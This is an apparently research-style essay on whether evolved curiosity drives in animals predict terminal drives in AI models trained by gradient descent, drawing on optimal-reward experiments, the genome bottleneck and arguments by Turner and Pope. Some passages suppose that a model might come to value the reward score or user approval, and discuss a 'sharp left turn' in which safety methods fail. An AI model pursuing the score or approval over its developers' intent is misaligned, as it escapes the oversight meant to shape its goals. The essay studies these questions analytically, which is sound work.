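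During the half of its life when there was no food, the agent opened boxes. This taught it how to reach each box, so it was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. It also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, whereas an agent with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one for it to close. Agents with some other rewards kept the boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat. Opening boxes therefore improved the agent's fitness as long as it didn't displace eating. However, the agent was rewarded for opening boxes, which is much narrower than being rewarded for gaining information.

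### The bird that stopped finding worms

The second experiment is closer to curiosity. A simulated bird lived in three dead-end corridors joined at one end, and a worm lay at the far end of one of them. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the far end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only from the same square. It built a model of its world by counting what had followed each of its actions, and used that model to plan its moves. Its fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

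Over its lifetime, the bird ate an average of 1.09 worms when it was rewarded only for eating, 60.5 when it moved at random, and 408.7 with the best reward.

The first result looks absurd, since this bird wanted exactly what its fitness depended on. The problem was its model, which treated what the bird could currently see as all there was to know. At first every action looked equally worthless, so the bird wandered at random until it found and ate a worm. Its model then predicted that worms appear in that place. If the bird had gone there k times and found a worm once, the model put the chance at 1/k, which shrinks with each failure but never reaches zero. The model gave no chance of a worm anywhere the bird had never found one, and predicted that untried actions would have no effect. The bird therefore kept returning to the corridor it had emptied, even though no worm could reappear there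 until it had eaten somewhere else.

The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. Novelty is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earns no novelty reward. An action the bird has not taken for ten steps earns 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, six times the reward for a worm. The bird's model was as wrong as before, but the reward for going to places it had not visited lately outweighed the reward for the imaginary worm, so it searched the corridors systematically.

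The bird still needed some reward for eating, since otherwise it would have eaten worms only while trying out actions. Even so, remarkably little of the best reward concerned eating, the only thing that counted towards fitness.

The result is a clear example of a terminal drive that a process selecting only for fitness would favour. But the researchers gave the search just two ingredients, eating and novelty, and included novelty because they expected exploration to help. The experiment shows that a novelty drive can win by a wide margin once it is available, but not how likely selection is to produce one.

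A corridor became attractive to the bird again once enough steps had passed, whether or not there was anything to learn in it, so the bird did not want information as such either. The animal evidence supports this sort of narrow drive.

### Why a temporary bonus would not have worked

Engineers often give a learning program extra reward to get it started. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a class of bonuses that can speed up learning without distracting the program from its task. Each situation has a number, called its potential. In the simplest version, the program gains reward equal to any rise in potential and loses reward equal to any fall. A series of moves that ends where it began earns no net bonus, so the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

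This guarantee would make such a bonus useless to the bird, because it holds for any model of the world, including the bird's mistaken one. Under that model, the best policy was to keep returning to the empty corridor, so the bird would have kept returning even with the bonus. It escaped because a different kind of reward permanently changed which policy looked best.

In the box example, a bonus of this class can fail in a different way, by fading too early. For many learning programs, such a bonus has the same effect as initial guesses about the value of each action, which experience gradually replaces. Singh and colleagues point out that a bonus for handling boxes would help only if it lasted until the food arrived. Otherwise, the agent would lose the habit during the half of its life without food.

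A lasting bonus strong enough to make an agent act against a bad model can also make it act against a good one. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), rewards for exploration are known to change which policy is best. The standard example is the "noisy TV", a source of endless random change that keeps an agent's attention while it neglects its task. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with one such reward seek out risky situations, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment in which a curious agent could change the channel of a television. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning, although such agents sometimes still found the real reward.

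### Different limits, different drives

If intrinsic reward makes up for an agent's limits, it should stop helping when those limits disappear. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with the same corridors. This time the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. Eight moves were enough to reach a worm from any position.

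A bird that could not plan acted at random, whatever its reward. A bird that could plan eight or more moves ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. At the depths in between, adding a reward for novelty helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two more moves ahead. The researchers expect other limits to follow this pattern, with the greatest benefit at intermediate levels of ability.

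The result also weakens the link between novelty and information. This bird already knew where the worm was, and it benefited from seeking novelty because moving around brought the worm within planning range. A drive that looks like curiosity can evidently be beneficial for reasons that have little to do with learning.

The researchers then compared the bird that could not see distant worms with one that had no such limits. The unlimited bird remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal and planned accordingly. Over a much longer run, it ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the limited bird with the best reward. The novelty drive thus got the limited bird about two thirds as much food as memory and better planning got the unlimited one. The unlimited bird searched the corridors without any reward for novelty, investigating by calculation alone, a possibility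 Soares had raised.

In another experiment, the best reward was nearly the opposite of curiosity. Two squares in the middle of the grid formed a dark room, where the agent could not tell them apart and so could not model its own movements. When rewarded only for eating, the agent kept going in and coming out on the same side. The best reward also penalised places where the agent's model made errors, with a weight of −0.963, and gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions, which faded with experience. With this reward, the agent took the long way round the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, compared with 0.014 when rewarded only for eating.

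When the researchers moved this reward to a grid where a strong fan disrupted the agent's model, it did almost as well as a reward they had tuned for the fan. The aversion helped there too because the agent had a similar weakness in both environments. This suggests how selection could produce a fairly general drive without any single environment requiring it, although the drive in this case was to avoid what the agent could not predict.

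The best reward can rank outcomes in the opposite order from their value to the agent. Sorg's dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), describes an agent that could eat worms or use them as bait for fish. A fish was worth 25 times as much as a worm, but the agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn fishing. If its life lasted between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it had time to learn but too little time to profit, so the best reward made worms attractive and fish strongly unpleasant. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favored fish and made worms unpleasant so that the agent would not eat its bait.

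Given these cases, it is unsafe to infer that an animal has a drive for information just because information is useful to it. Selection might favour a love of novelty, a fear of the unpredictable or indifference to both, depending on the animal's limitations and lifespan. The premise that animals are curious because information helped them reproduce is most plausible for animals that plan only a short way ahead, remember imperfectly and live where resources keep moving. A great many mammals and birds probably fit this description, but the models do not show that all of them do.

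### When it pays to want the means

Rayo and Robson (2012) state the general condition most clearly in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*. They treat nature as a principal that designs an agent, a metaphor for the outcome of long selection. Nature's information covers what has stayed constant for many generations, such as the value of fatty food, while the agent's covers its current circumstances, such as where the prey is standing.

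An agent with both the ancestral information and information about local conditions would need to want only offspring. If nature could instead specify the best act for every local circumstance, it could build an automaton that didn't need to understand anything. Rayo and Robson consider both cases unrealistic. People are not born knowing whether a possible partner has a compatible immune system, but partners who do seem to smell good to them. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that lacks the ancestral information but can respond to local conditions makes the best choices when its utility is the value of offspring plus a term for the act itself.

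A terminal drive is therefore useful when a learner is limited and its designer can set what it wants but not what it knows. Both conditions are necessary, because a learner without limits would gain nothing from the drive, and a designer that could correct the learner's knowledge or dictate its actions would not need it.

Animals plausibly meet the condition, because selection can adjust their reward circuitry separately from what each animal learns. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that nature does not define a reward function for organisms, so evolution must have produced their preferences. The models assume a place for those preferences. Samuelson and Swinkels give their agent a utility separate from its estimates, and Singh and colleagues give theirs a reward function separate from its learning. Because the models assume this separation, they cannot settle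 the disputed question of whether anything inside a trained network corresponds to that utility or reward function.

The rule "accept if y + δ > 0" makes the choice depend only on the sum. If an agent underrates inspection by 0.1, selection could correct its choices by adding a desire worth 0.1, raising the estimate by 0.1, or building in a habit of inspecting whenever the estimate is above −0.1. All three agents would make the same choices and leave the same number of offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels derive a desire because they assume that selection cannot tailor the agent's beliefs to each situation. Gradient descent has no such restriction, because the parameters it adjusts include any that produce a network's estimates or habits.

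Gradient methods can find useful intrinsic rewards. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a way to improve an agent's reward function step by step during its life. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* describes later work that similarly adjusts intrinsic rewards to increase return on the designers' task. But the designers of these systems had already built in a reward function for the method to adjust, so we can't infer from their success whether an ordinary network would develop one for itself.

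An agent that learned that a particular look was worthless would stop if it had merely overestimated the value of looking, but would carry on if it wanted to look. The difference is therefore more than verbal, although one might argue otherwise from *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001). The paper considers individuals that face gambles with unknown odds, and shows that any rule that deals optimally with all such gambles must produce choices that imply one particular utility function, even if the rule contains no reference to utility. A network that learned to explore well might in this sense have a utility too, whatever its internal structure.

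## What a genome can specify and what gradient descent can

Critics of the comparison with AI argue that selection has limits that gradient descent does not. Selection can change a brain only by changing the genome, which is too small to specify every connection in a large brain. An animal's genes are also in place before it has learned anything, so they cannot refer directly to the concepts it will acquire. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, including the parameters that hold its concepts. If evolution produced a curiosity drive because of the genome's limits, there might be no reason for a training method without those limits to produce one.

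### How much a genome can hold

The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, worked out the mismatch for humans. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four letters, so each can hold two bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The genome can therefore hold at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) each, which makes about 10¹⁴ synapses. It takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits to name the neuron at the other end of a synapse, so a full list would need

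10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A list of a brain's connections would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome could hold, even if the genome described nothing else and the list left out how strong each connection is. The limit on how much the genome can specify about a brain is called the genome bottleneck.

Much of the genome is also close to random. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives a rough minimum of 49 megabytes for the part that selection has shaped, which is 7% of the genome's 700 megabytes. If all of that described the brain, there would be one bit for every 250,000 synapses.

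Large language models have fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, but training sets every one of them. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 10¹² parameters. These take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, 5,000 times as many as the genome can hold.

The bottleneck does not affect all animals equally. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome could easily list all of their connections. Genomes can also be much larger than the human one. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times larger. In mammals, the genome has to rely on wiring rules instead of a list. A short rule can produce a huge network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

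Short rules can also produce specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and Zador reports that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' burrows. So the bottleneck does not prevent the genome from specifying a drive. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning and reward systems bear on AI, guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Five thousand lines of 40 characters come to 0.2 megabytes, a small part of even the 49-megabyte estimate. The genome has no room for the long list of particular things that people come to want.

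### How fast selection can add to it

Selection also takes time to add information to the genome. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit first derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring, the information expressed in the bodies and behaviour of a species can grow in the long run by at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. Eight offspring per pair would allow two bits. Those bits must cover the immune system and the limbs as well as the brain, so Worden expects the brain's share to be less than one bit per generation. At 20 years per generation, the human brain would have gained less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, over the two million years in which it expanded.

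In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a far higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. His model has G places in the genome, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Mixing the parents' genes makes offspring differ in fitness by roughly √G. Removing the less fit half each generation then raises average fitness by an amount of the same order. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

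Worden objects that good genes do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if a single enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. This is a fair criticism of MacKay's model, but it does not establish Worden's own limit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

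Here N is the size of the population, not the number of offspring, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies and is the average of w log₂ w, where w is an individual's fitness divided by the population average. A sexual population of 10,000 with C = 0.001 could gain up to 20 bits per generation.

The bound grows with the population because weak selection can accumulate up to N bits per unit of C, while the strongest selection accumulates only one. Hledík and colleagues say that earlier work, including Worden's, found much stricter limits because its models left out chance. Their own figure is an upper limit, and real populations use some of their selection to remove harmful mutations.

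Even the strictest of these limits leaves ample time for mammals to have evolved a drive towards novelty, since they have had tens of millions of generations. The limits matter more for traits that are recent and specific to humans. If Worden is right, selection can have added very little to the genome that is specific to curiosity about mathematics or distant stars, and such interests probably come from older drives combined with learning.

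### What a bottleneck does to a network

Zador suggests that a small genome favours generic wiring rules, which are more likely to work in new circumstances. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this idea with two artificial networks. One performed a task. The other, much smaller, represented the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to the result, and rebuilt the large one from the small one.

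A "genome" with 322 times fewer parameters than the network it described produced a network that recognised handwritten digits with 94% accuracy before any training of its own. An ordinary trained network reached about 98%. A genome with 1,038 times fewer parameters still produced 79% accuracy.

A simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward often learned odd solutions under ordinary training, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. With networks that had passed through the bottleneck, at a compression of only 4.9 times, it ran conventionally. These networks also adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%, because the odd solutions worked poorly in higher gravity and the other networks had to unlearn them.

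Compression did not always help. Networks compressed on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than untrained ones. When networks were compressed on photographs, their early layers, which detect simple visual features, helped them learn a new set of images, but their last layers slowed learning. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that compression simplified connections without reducing performance on two tasks.

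Both studies used gradient descent to train networks with and without the bottleneck, so the simpler solutions came from the bottleneck, not the training method. This gives some support to the critics' view that a genome's limits shape what it produces. But running normally is a skill rather than a drive, and neither study tested whether a bottleneck favours general drives.

### Concepts without an address

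The genome's capacity would not matter much if short genetic instructions could refer to things the brain will learn. "Fear death" would be one such instruction, but in 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a genome probably cannot encode it, because it cannot specify where in the brain the concept of death will be.

Turner assumes that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its learning, starts out roughly random in its fine details. Experience then determines which neurons come to represent death, so they differ from person to person. A gene that connected a particular group of neurons to a fear circuit would connect the right group only by luck. Turner compares this to the problem facing a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably contain a concept of a tree, but the developer cannot write a program in advance that finds it.

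The genome can specify responses to signals that arrive at a predictable place. Taste buds detect sweetness, for example, and a simple circuit connected to the eye could respond to something like a baby's face. Turner concludes that the genome specifies fairly simple machinery, including reward circuitry that responds to such signals, and that people learn most of their values. Turner lists thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner and one's own family among the things the genome cannot detect directly.

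Turner cites people born blind as evidence that concepts do not settle in roughly the same place in everybody, which would prevent the genome from using their location. Blind people's brains divide up their functions very differently. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would presumably miss it in blind people, who still care about others. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since a difference in where functions lie does not show how the brain encodes a concept or what else might locate it.

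### Pointing at a concept indirectly

One critic replied that the genome could pick out a concept by examples. Suppose it encoded a few compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, a circuit could find the neurons that responded most strongly to those pictures and connect them to reward, without needing a definition of a tree. The genome could single out death in the same way, as whatever follows grave illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act.

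Turner accepted that such a genome is possible in theory but doubted that evolution had found one. Turner added that illness and loss of power are also learned concepts. Turner first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%. These are personal estimates, and other participants in the discussion thought access was much more likely.

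Imprinting shows that a crude innate cue can lead reliably to a learned concept in normal surroundings. A newly hatched chick follows a large moving object nearby, which is nearly always its mother, and then learns to recognise that particular object. If the object is a person, the chick follows the person. Turner does not count this as access to the concept, since the cue is visible, but the difference may not matter much for predicting what an animal will want.

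Another critic pointed out that animals had systems for regulating hunger, fear and sex long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns to predict the signals of these older systems, so the thought of an armed stranger can trigger a bodily fear response. On this view, the genome doesn't need to locate the concept of an armed stranger in the brain, because learning connects that concept to fear. Turner agreed that this probably happens to some extent but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

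An evolutionary psychologist objected that values are partly heritable, and that the influence of genes on behavioural traits tends to grow with age, whereas one might expect it to fade if people learned their values from scratch. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that they do not predict low heritability, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values. Byrnes suggested that the influence of genes grows with age because people born with different reward circuitry take years to find the ideas and ways of living that suit it. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people goes with differences in their genes, but it does not show whether those genes act on a concept or on a reward.

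The same psychologist argued that evolution never needed to locate anything, because it produced the spine and the retina by keeping variants that worked and could have produced a fear of death the same way. Pope answered that selection can keep only mechanisms that genes can build, and that his own argument is about which mechanisms those are. This seems right, but it makes the conclusion depend on details of brain development that nobody understands well enough.

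People reliably come to care about their families, food and even dogs, whatever the mechanism, and Turner regards this as the puzzle to explain. Because the genome has limited access to learned concepts, this reliability suggests that such values grow from simple cues in surroundings that most people share. The results of evolution can therefore be predictable despite that limited access.

### The missing concept of fitness

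Access also bears on why people want things other than reproduction. Pope argues that selection could not have made people want inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of one's genes passed on through relatives as well as one's own children, because no ancestral human had the concept. Selection acts only on differences between individuals, and if nobody can think of fitness, nobody can value it more than anyone else does.

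Evan Hubinger and co-authors made a related point in 2019 about how long a description of a drive the genome would need. Early humans could not observe DNA or see how their actions affected its spread, so to want fitness they would have needed an inborn model of both. A drive concerning food or pain can have a much shorter description because the senses supply most of what the drive refers to.

This explains why nobody is born wanting inclusive genetic fitness, but not why the wish for many surviving children doesn't outweigh every other wish. Ancestral humans knew what children were and presumably differed in how much they wanted them, so selection could have made that wish dominant. The limits Rayo and Robson describe on what people could learn about the causes of reproduction probably explain more of this than a missing concept does.

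Pope's argument still weakens one inference from evolution to AI. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and what it means to help someone. It can have a concept of what its developers intend, or of the score itself, whereas early humans had no concept of fitness. The human case is therefore poor evidence that a model could not come to want either of these, although having a concept of something does not guarantee valuing it.

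### Why curiosity is easy to specify

Curiosity needs no address for any particular concept. A circuit can measure prediction error by comparing what the senses deliver, x, with what the brain predicted, x̂:

prediction error = |x − x̂|.

Comparing a prediction with the sensory signal that follows works the same way whether the prediction was about the weather or a door, and it can happen where the senses' signals arrive. Novelty is just as simple to measure. The simulated bird's novelty reward needed only a count of steps, and a neuron that responds less each time a signal repeats does something similar. Even a reward for learning, which would avoid the noisy-TV problem, needs only the earlier prediction error minus the current one.

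This is compatible with the pathway from the temporal cortex to the zona incerta that Ogasawara and colleagues' monkey experiments suggest. Genes could plausibly lay down such a connection without specifying which neurons in the temporal cortex will represent which object.

A genome can make an animal want surprises much more easily than it can make it want useful facts, because the animal has to learn most of what determines how useful a fact is. This fits the animal experiments.

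Some inborn curiosity is about a particular subject, which would count against the account if it held that curiosity is always this general. Zador cites monkeys that had never seen a face and preferred faces as soon as they saw some. Some researchers think people are born with a tendency to pay attention to shapes resembling snakes and spiders, which makes it easier to learn to fear them. But faces and snakes look distinctive, so a simple visual circuit could pick them out. Advance notice about water needs no visual cue, since the dopamine system already carries a signal of how much water to expect.

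People are also curious about secrets, their ancestors and what happens after death, none of which has a characteristic look or sound. If Turner is right, curiosity about these subjects must develop through experience and culture from more general drives, such as an interest in faces and voices or a liking for surprise. Strong curiosity about such a subject in people whose upbringing gave them no reason for it would be evidence against this. Finding that an interest in family history is heritable would not be enough, because the genes might affect curiosity or sociability in general.

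Selection is likely to produce a curiosity drive because curiosity is easy to specify, but this ease matters partly because a genome cannot specify many of the alternatives. That weakens the argument from evolution, since a process that could attach value to any concept would have less need for a drive that doesn't refer to any particular concept.

### Reaching a concept through the gradient

Gradient descent does not need the address of a concept. Suppose that one unit in a network represents trees, with activity h, and that it affects a later quantity z through a connection of strength w, so that z includes the product w × h. The effect of w on the loss J is then

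∂J/∂w = ∂J/∂z × h.

Training adjusts the connection whenever the tree unit is active and a change in z would improve the score, no matter where the unit is in the network. A real network usually spreads a concept over many units, but the same calculation applies to each of their connections.

Under this formula, the connection never changes if h is zero throughout training, however useful the concept might have been. Turner makes the same point about people, arguing that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so someone who never thinks about genetic fitness cannot come to value it in this way. Gradient descent can therefore change connections only from concepts the network already has and uses during training. Pretraining greatly increases the number of these concepts before reinforcement learning starts.

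Developers do not gain the same access, because they choose the examples and the reward, and the gradient then strengthens whichever concepts contributed to a high score. A developer who wants a model to value honesty cannot select that concept any more directly than Turner's developer could select the concept of trees. Interpretability research, which tries to find concepts inside trained networks, might change this, but ordinary training does not rely on it.

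### About one bit per episode

Whether gradient descent escapes the limit on capacity depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the model receives a correction for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Ord's figures for GPT-4 are 3 × 10¹³ bits of parameters and about 10¹³ tokens of text, or about three bits of storage per token. The model therefore had room to store a good deal, though this ratio does not measure how much it learned from each token. Compared with a genome, pretraining has an enormous amount of both information and space.

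Reinforcement learning on outcomes is different. The model writes a long response, perhaps thousands of tokens, and then receives a single mark for success or failure. Such a mark carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass-or-fail outcome carries one bit of information on average when the probability of success, p, is ½, but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because failure is then almost certain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that this compounds another disadvantage of reinforcement learning. Each sample takes far more computation to produce and, for most of training, also carries far less information. Ord estimates that long episodes yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

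Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested what this means for how large a change training makes. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest version, rank 1, the change to each table of parameters is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, that takes 8,192 new numbers instead of almost 17 million.

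The company trained Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Training only a rank-1 addition of three million parameters worked as well as training all the model's parameters. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the addition had more than enough parameters to store them. In supervised training, where every token provides a signal, small additions lacked the capacity for large sets of examples and learned more slowly.

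By the same count, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its reasoning model R1-Zero at most 5.3 million bits of reward, because it trained the model on 5.3 million attempts. That is 0.7 megabytes, about a seventieth of the rough minimum for the information that selection has put into the human genome. Measured by the information in its reward, this kind of training is a tighter bottleneck than the genome, although it starts with a model that has already learned a lot from pretraining.

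### What so few bits can teach

If the reward supplies few bits, it might favour short, general dispositions, as a small genome does. A series of n yes-or-no marks can distinguish at most 2ⁿ alternatives, so it cannot single out a change that takes much more than n bits to describe. General habits also have more chances to be rewarded. In Thinking Machines' run, the reward gave at most 32 bits about any one problem, but a habit of checking one's work could earn reward in all 320,000 attempts.

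The habits that emerged fit this expectation. In a larger experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 model, both LoRA and full training led the model to backtrack, check its own answers and explore different approaches within a response. These habits are general, and a small change to the model was enough to produce them. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the related claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already present in the pretrained model, and treats the method's success as a puzzle. If the pretrained model can already explore alternatives, a few bits may be enough to make it do so more often.

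None of this shows that training tends to find the shortest change. Thinking Machines found that a small change is sufficient, but full training may not arrive at one as simple. Each update depends on every token of the model's response, so one bit of reward can strengthen thousands of details that had nothing to do with success. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave Shuvaev's cheetah odd ways of moving, which only the added bottleneck removed. Its reward measured speed, however, so the experiment did not test a reward with little information. Developers can also supply more information by grading each step of a response.

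Even if having few bits does favour short changes, the length of a change depends on what the learner already contains. A genome has to build a drive from signals such as taste, movement and surprise, and curiosity can be specified briefly in those terms. A pretrained model can build a drive from concepts it already has. "Seek what is new" may then be no shorter than "seek the user's approval" or "keep the code tidy", and gradient descent will favour whichever accompanied reward more often. This gives more support to the broad conclusion, that models may come to want some useful means for its own sake, than to the narrow one, that they may come to want information in this way. Curiosity would have an advantage in a language model only if exploring earned reward more consistently than the other habits the model could learn.

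## Whether training resembles evolution or a lifetime of learning

Some critics compare training to one animal's lifetime of learning instead of the evolution of its species, because gradient descent adjusts a network directly, much as experience changes a brain. If they are right, the evolution of curiosity explains where animals got their rewards but is little help in predicting which terminal drives a trained model will acquire.

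### Three mappings

The argument from evolved curiosity treats training as a kind of evolution. On this view, gradient descent might build something inside a model that makes information attractive, without anyone designing it, much as natural selection apparently built circuits that make novelty attractive to animals.

If training is more like lifetime learning, the counterpart of the reward circuitry is the reward signal that developers compute during training, which lies outside the model. A model might then come to like looking for information because reward often followed, as a dog comes to like the sight of its lead because walks often followed. Hull used this process, called secondary reinforcement, to explain exploration in animals.

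Steven Byrnes extends the lifetime comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* by putting engineers in the place of evolution. In his version, the genome corresponds to the code they write for training and running a model, lifetime learning to the training run, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained model. An inborn curiosity drive would correspond to a reward for novelty in that code, like the one Singh and colleagues gave their simulated bird.

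| Mapping | Counterpart of the reward circuitry | Prediction about curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Something that training builds inside the model | A drive may appear without anyone designing it, if exploring raised the score |
| Training as lifetime learning | The reward signal during training, outside the model | The model may come to value exploring, if reward often followed it |
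| Genome as code (Byrnes) | The reward function that engineers write | An inborn drive requires engineers to write one; the model would have to learn any other liking for information |

The main disagreement is over whether training produces a reward system or only uses one that developers supply.

Byrnes was trying to predict how engineers would build human-level AI, and gave two general reasons to doubt that they would imitate evolution. First, people usually design such things directly. Those who wanted to copy birds' wings studied flight and tested designs rather than breeding flying machines over many generations, and people have invented learning algorithms directly too. Second, automated search works best for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as an image classifier that must capture the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles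 but can take weeks to run, so a search that reran it after every change would be far too slow.

Byrnes allowed that the comparison with evolution might hold for a model that starts with knowledge from training and keeps adding to it after training stops, but thought such a model unlikely. One reason was that the ability to learn a subject helps a model less during training if it already knows that subject. Language models have since moved somewhat closer to this case. For example, an agent can read an unfamiliar program and use what it found throughout a long task, although its parameters stay the same.

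In a study for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Ku, Griffiths and Chan compare what a model stores in its parameters to genetic adaptation, and what it learns from the text it is currently given to an organism's flexibility within its lifetime. They hypothesise that stable conditions favour storage in the parameters, while changing conditions with reliable cues favour learning from the text.

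Training may not fit neatly into either category. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, placed both pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and lifetime learning in a February 2026 interview with Patel. This is plausible for pretraining, which starts with random parameters and must therefore supply what an animal inherits as well as what it learns. Reinforcement learning begins with a network that already has many concepts, so it looks more like learning in an educated adult.

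The choice of mapping also depends on how much of an animal's mind is inborn. In an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes argued that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function. Byrnes contrasted this with the view of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who give lifetime learning a smaller role, and placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker. The more of an adult mind evolution designed, the more that mind resembles a trained model. Evidence that exploration appears soon after birth does not decide between these views, because Byrnes also expects some drives to be inborn.

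### Pope's case against using evolution

Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that selection shaped people's learning process and reward circuitry, and that these then produced their values. Someone who knows a person's learning process, rewards and surroundings would therefore learn nothing more about that person's values from evolutionary history:

P(values | learning process, rewards, surroundings, history) = P(values | learning process, rewards, surroundings).

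In statistical terms, the first three facts "screen off" the history. If we know that sugar triggers a child's reward circuitry and that the child has often eaten ice cream, we can predict that the child likes it. Learning why sugar helped our ancestors would not improve the prediction.

Pope also thinks that human learning provides more evidence than evolution does. Billions of people have learned from different rewards and upbringings, whereas the human species evolved only once. Researchers can observe learning today and intervene in it, but they must guess at many of the pressures on ancestral humans. Gradient descent resembles learning more than it resembles evolution, because gradient descent and learning both directly adjust a system with an enormous number of parameters.

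Pope estimated that predictions of how an AI's values will relate to its training objective should give about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including machine-learning results. Pope later said that these weights had shifted considerably towards machine-learning results after further study of deep learning.

The 4% is a weight on evidence, not an estimate of how much genes contribute to human values. One commenter asked whether a snake with human intelligence, raised among people, would share 96% of their values. Pope answered that the snake would probably value very different things because it would have different reward circuitry.

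The equation is sound, but the argument from evolved curiosity depends on an earlier step, in which selection produced the reward circuitry. If we knew everything a monkey found rewarding, knowing its ancestry would not help us predict what it would learn to like. But we do not know whether training will build a reward system inside a model, so how selection came to build one could still be informative. To exclude this evidence, Pope must also claim that the developers' reward signal fills the role of reward circuitry, so nothing in training favors building a counterpart inside the model.

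Another commenter gave some support for that claim, pointing out that selection gave people goals with frequent feedback during life, such as food, sex and love, because reproductive success comes too rarely to guide learning. Curiosity fits this description well, since an animal can make a prediction error every time it looks around. Developers can reward a model after every task, or even every step, which makes an internal substitute less necessary. But they don't always do this, and a model that works for hours before receiving any reward is in a position more like an animal's.

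### Can evolution be no evidence at all?

Pope (2023) made a stronger claim about a different prediction in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, general increase in an AI's abilities during which the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Some writers expect one because human abilities grew quickly after a long period of slow evolution.

Pope attributes the rapid growth of human abilities to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but people pass some of it on. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Pope calculates that even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Developers do not run billions of steps of learning and then discard nearly all the results, so AI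 could not make a comparable gain by preserving learning that was previously lost.

Pope concludes from this that, in general, we should not use an evolutionary outcome as evidence about AI if we understand the mechanism that produced it and AI development lacks that mechanism. Pope imagines a car company whose cars explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions.

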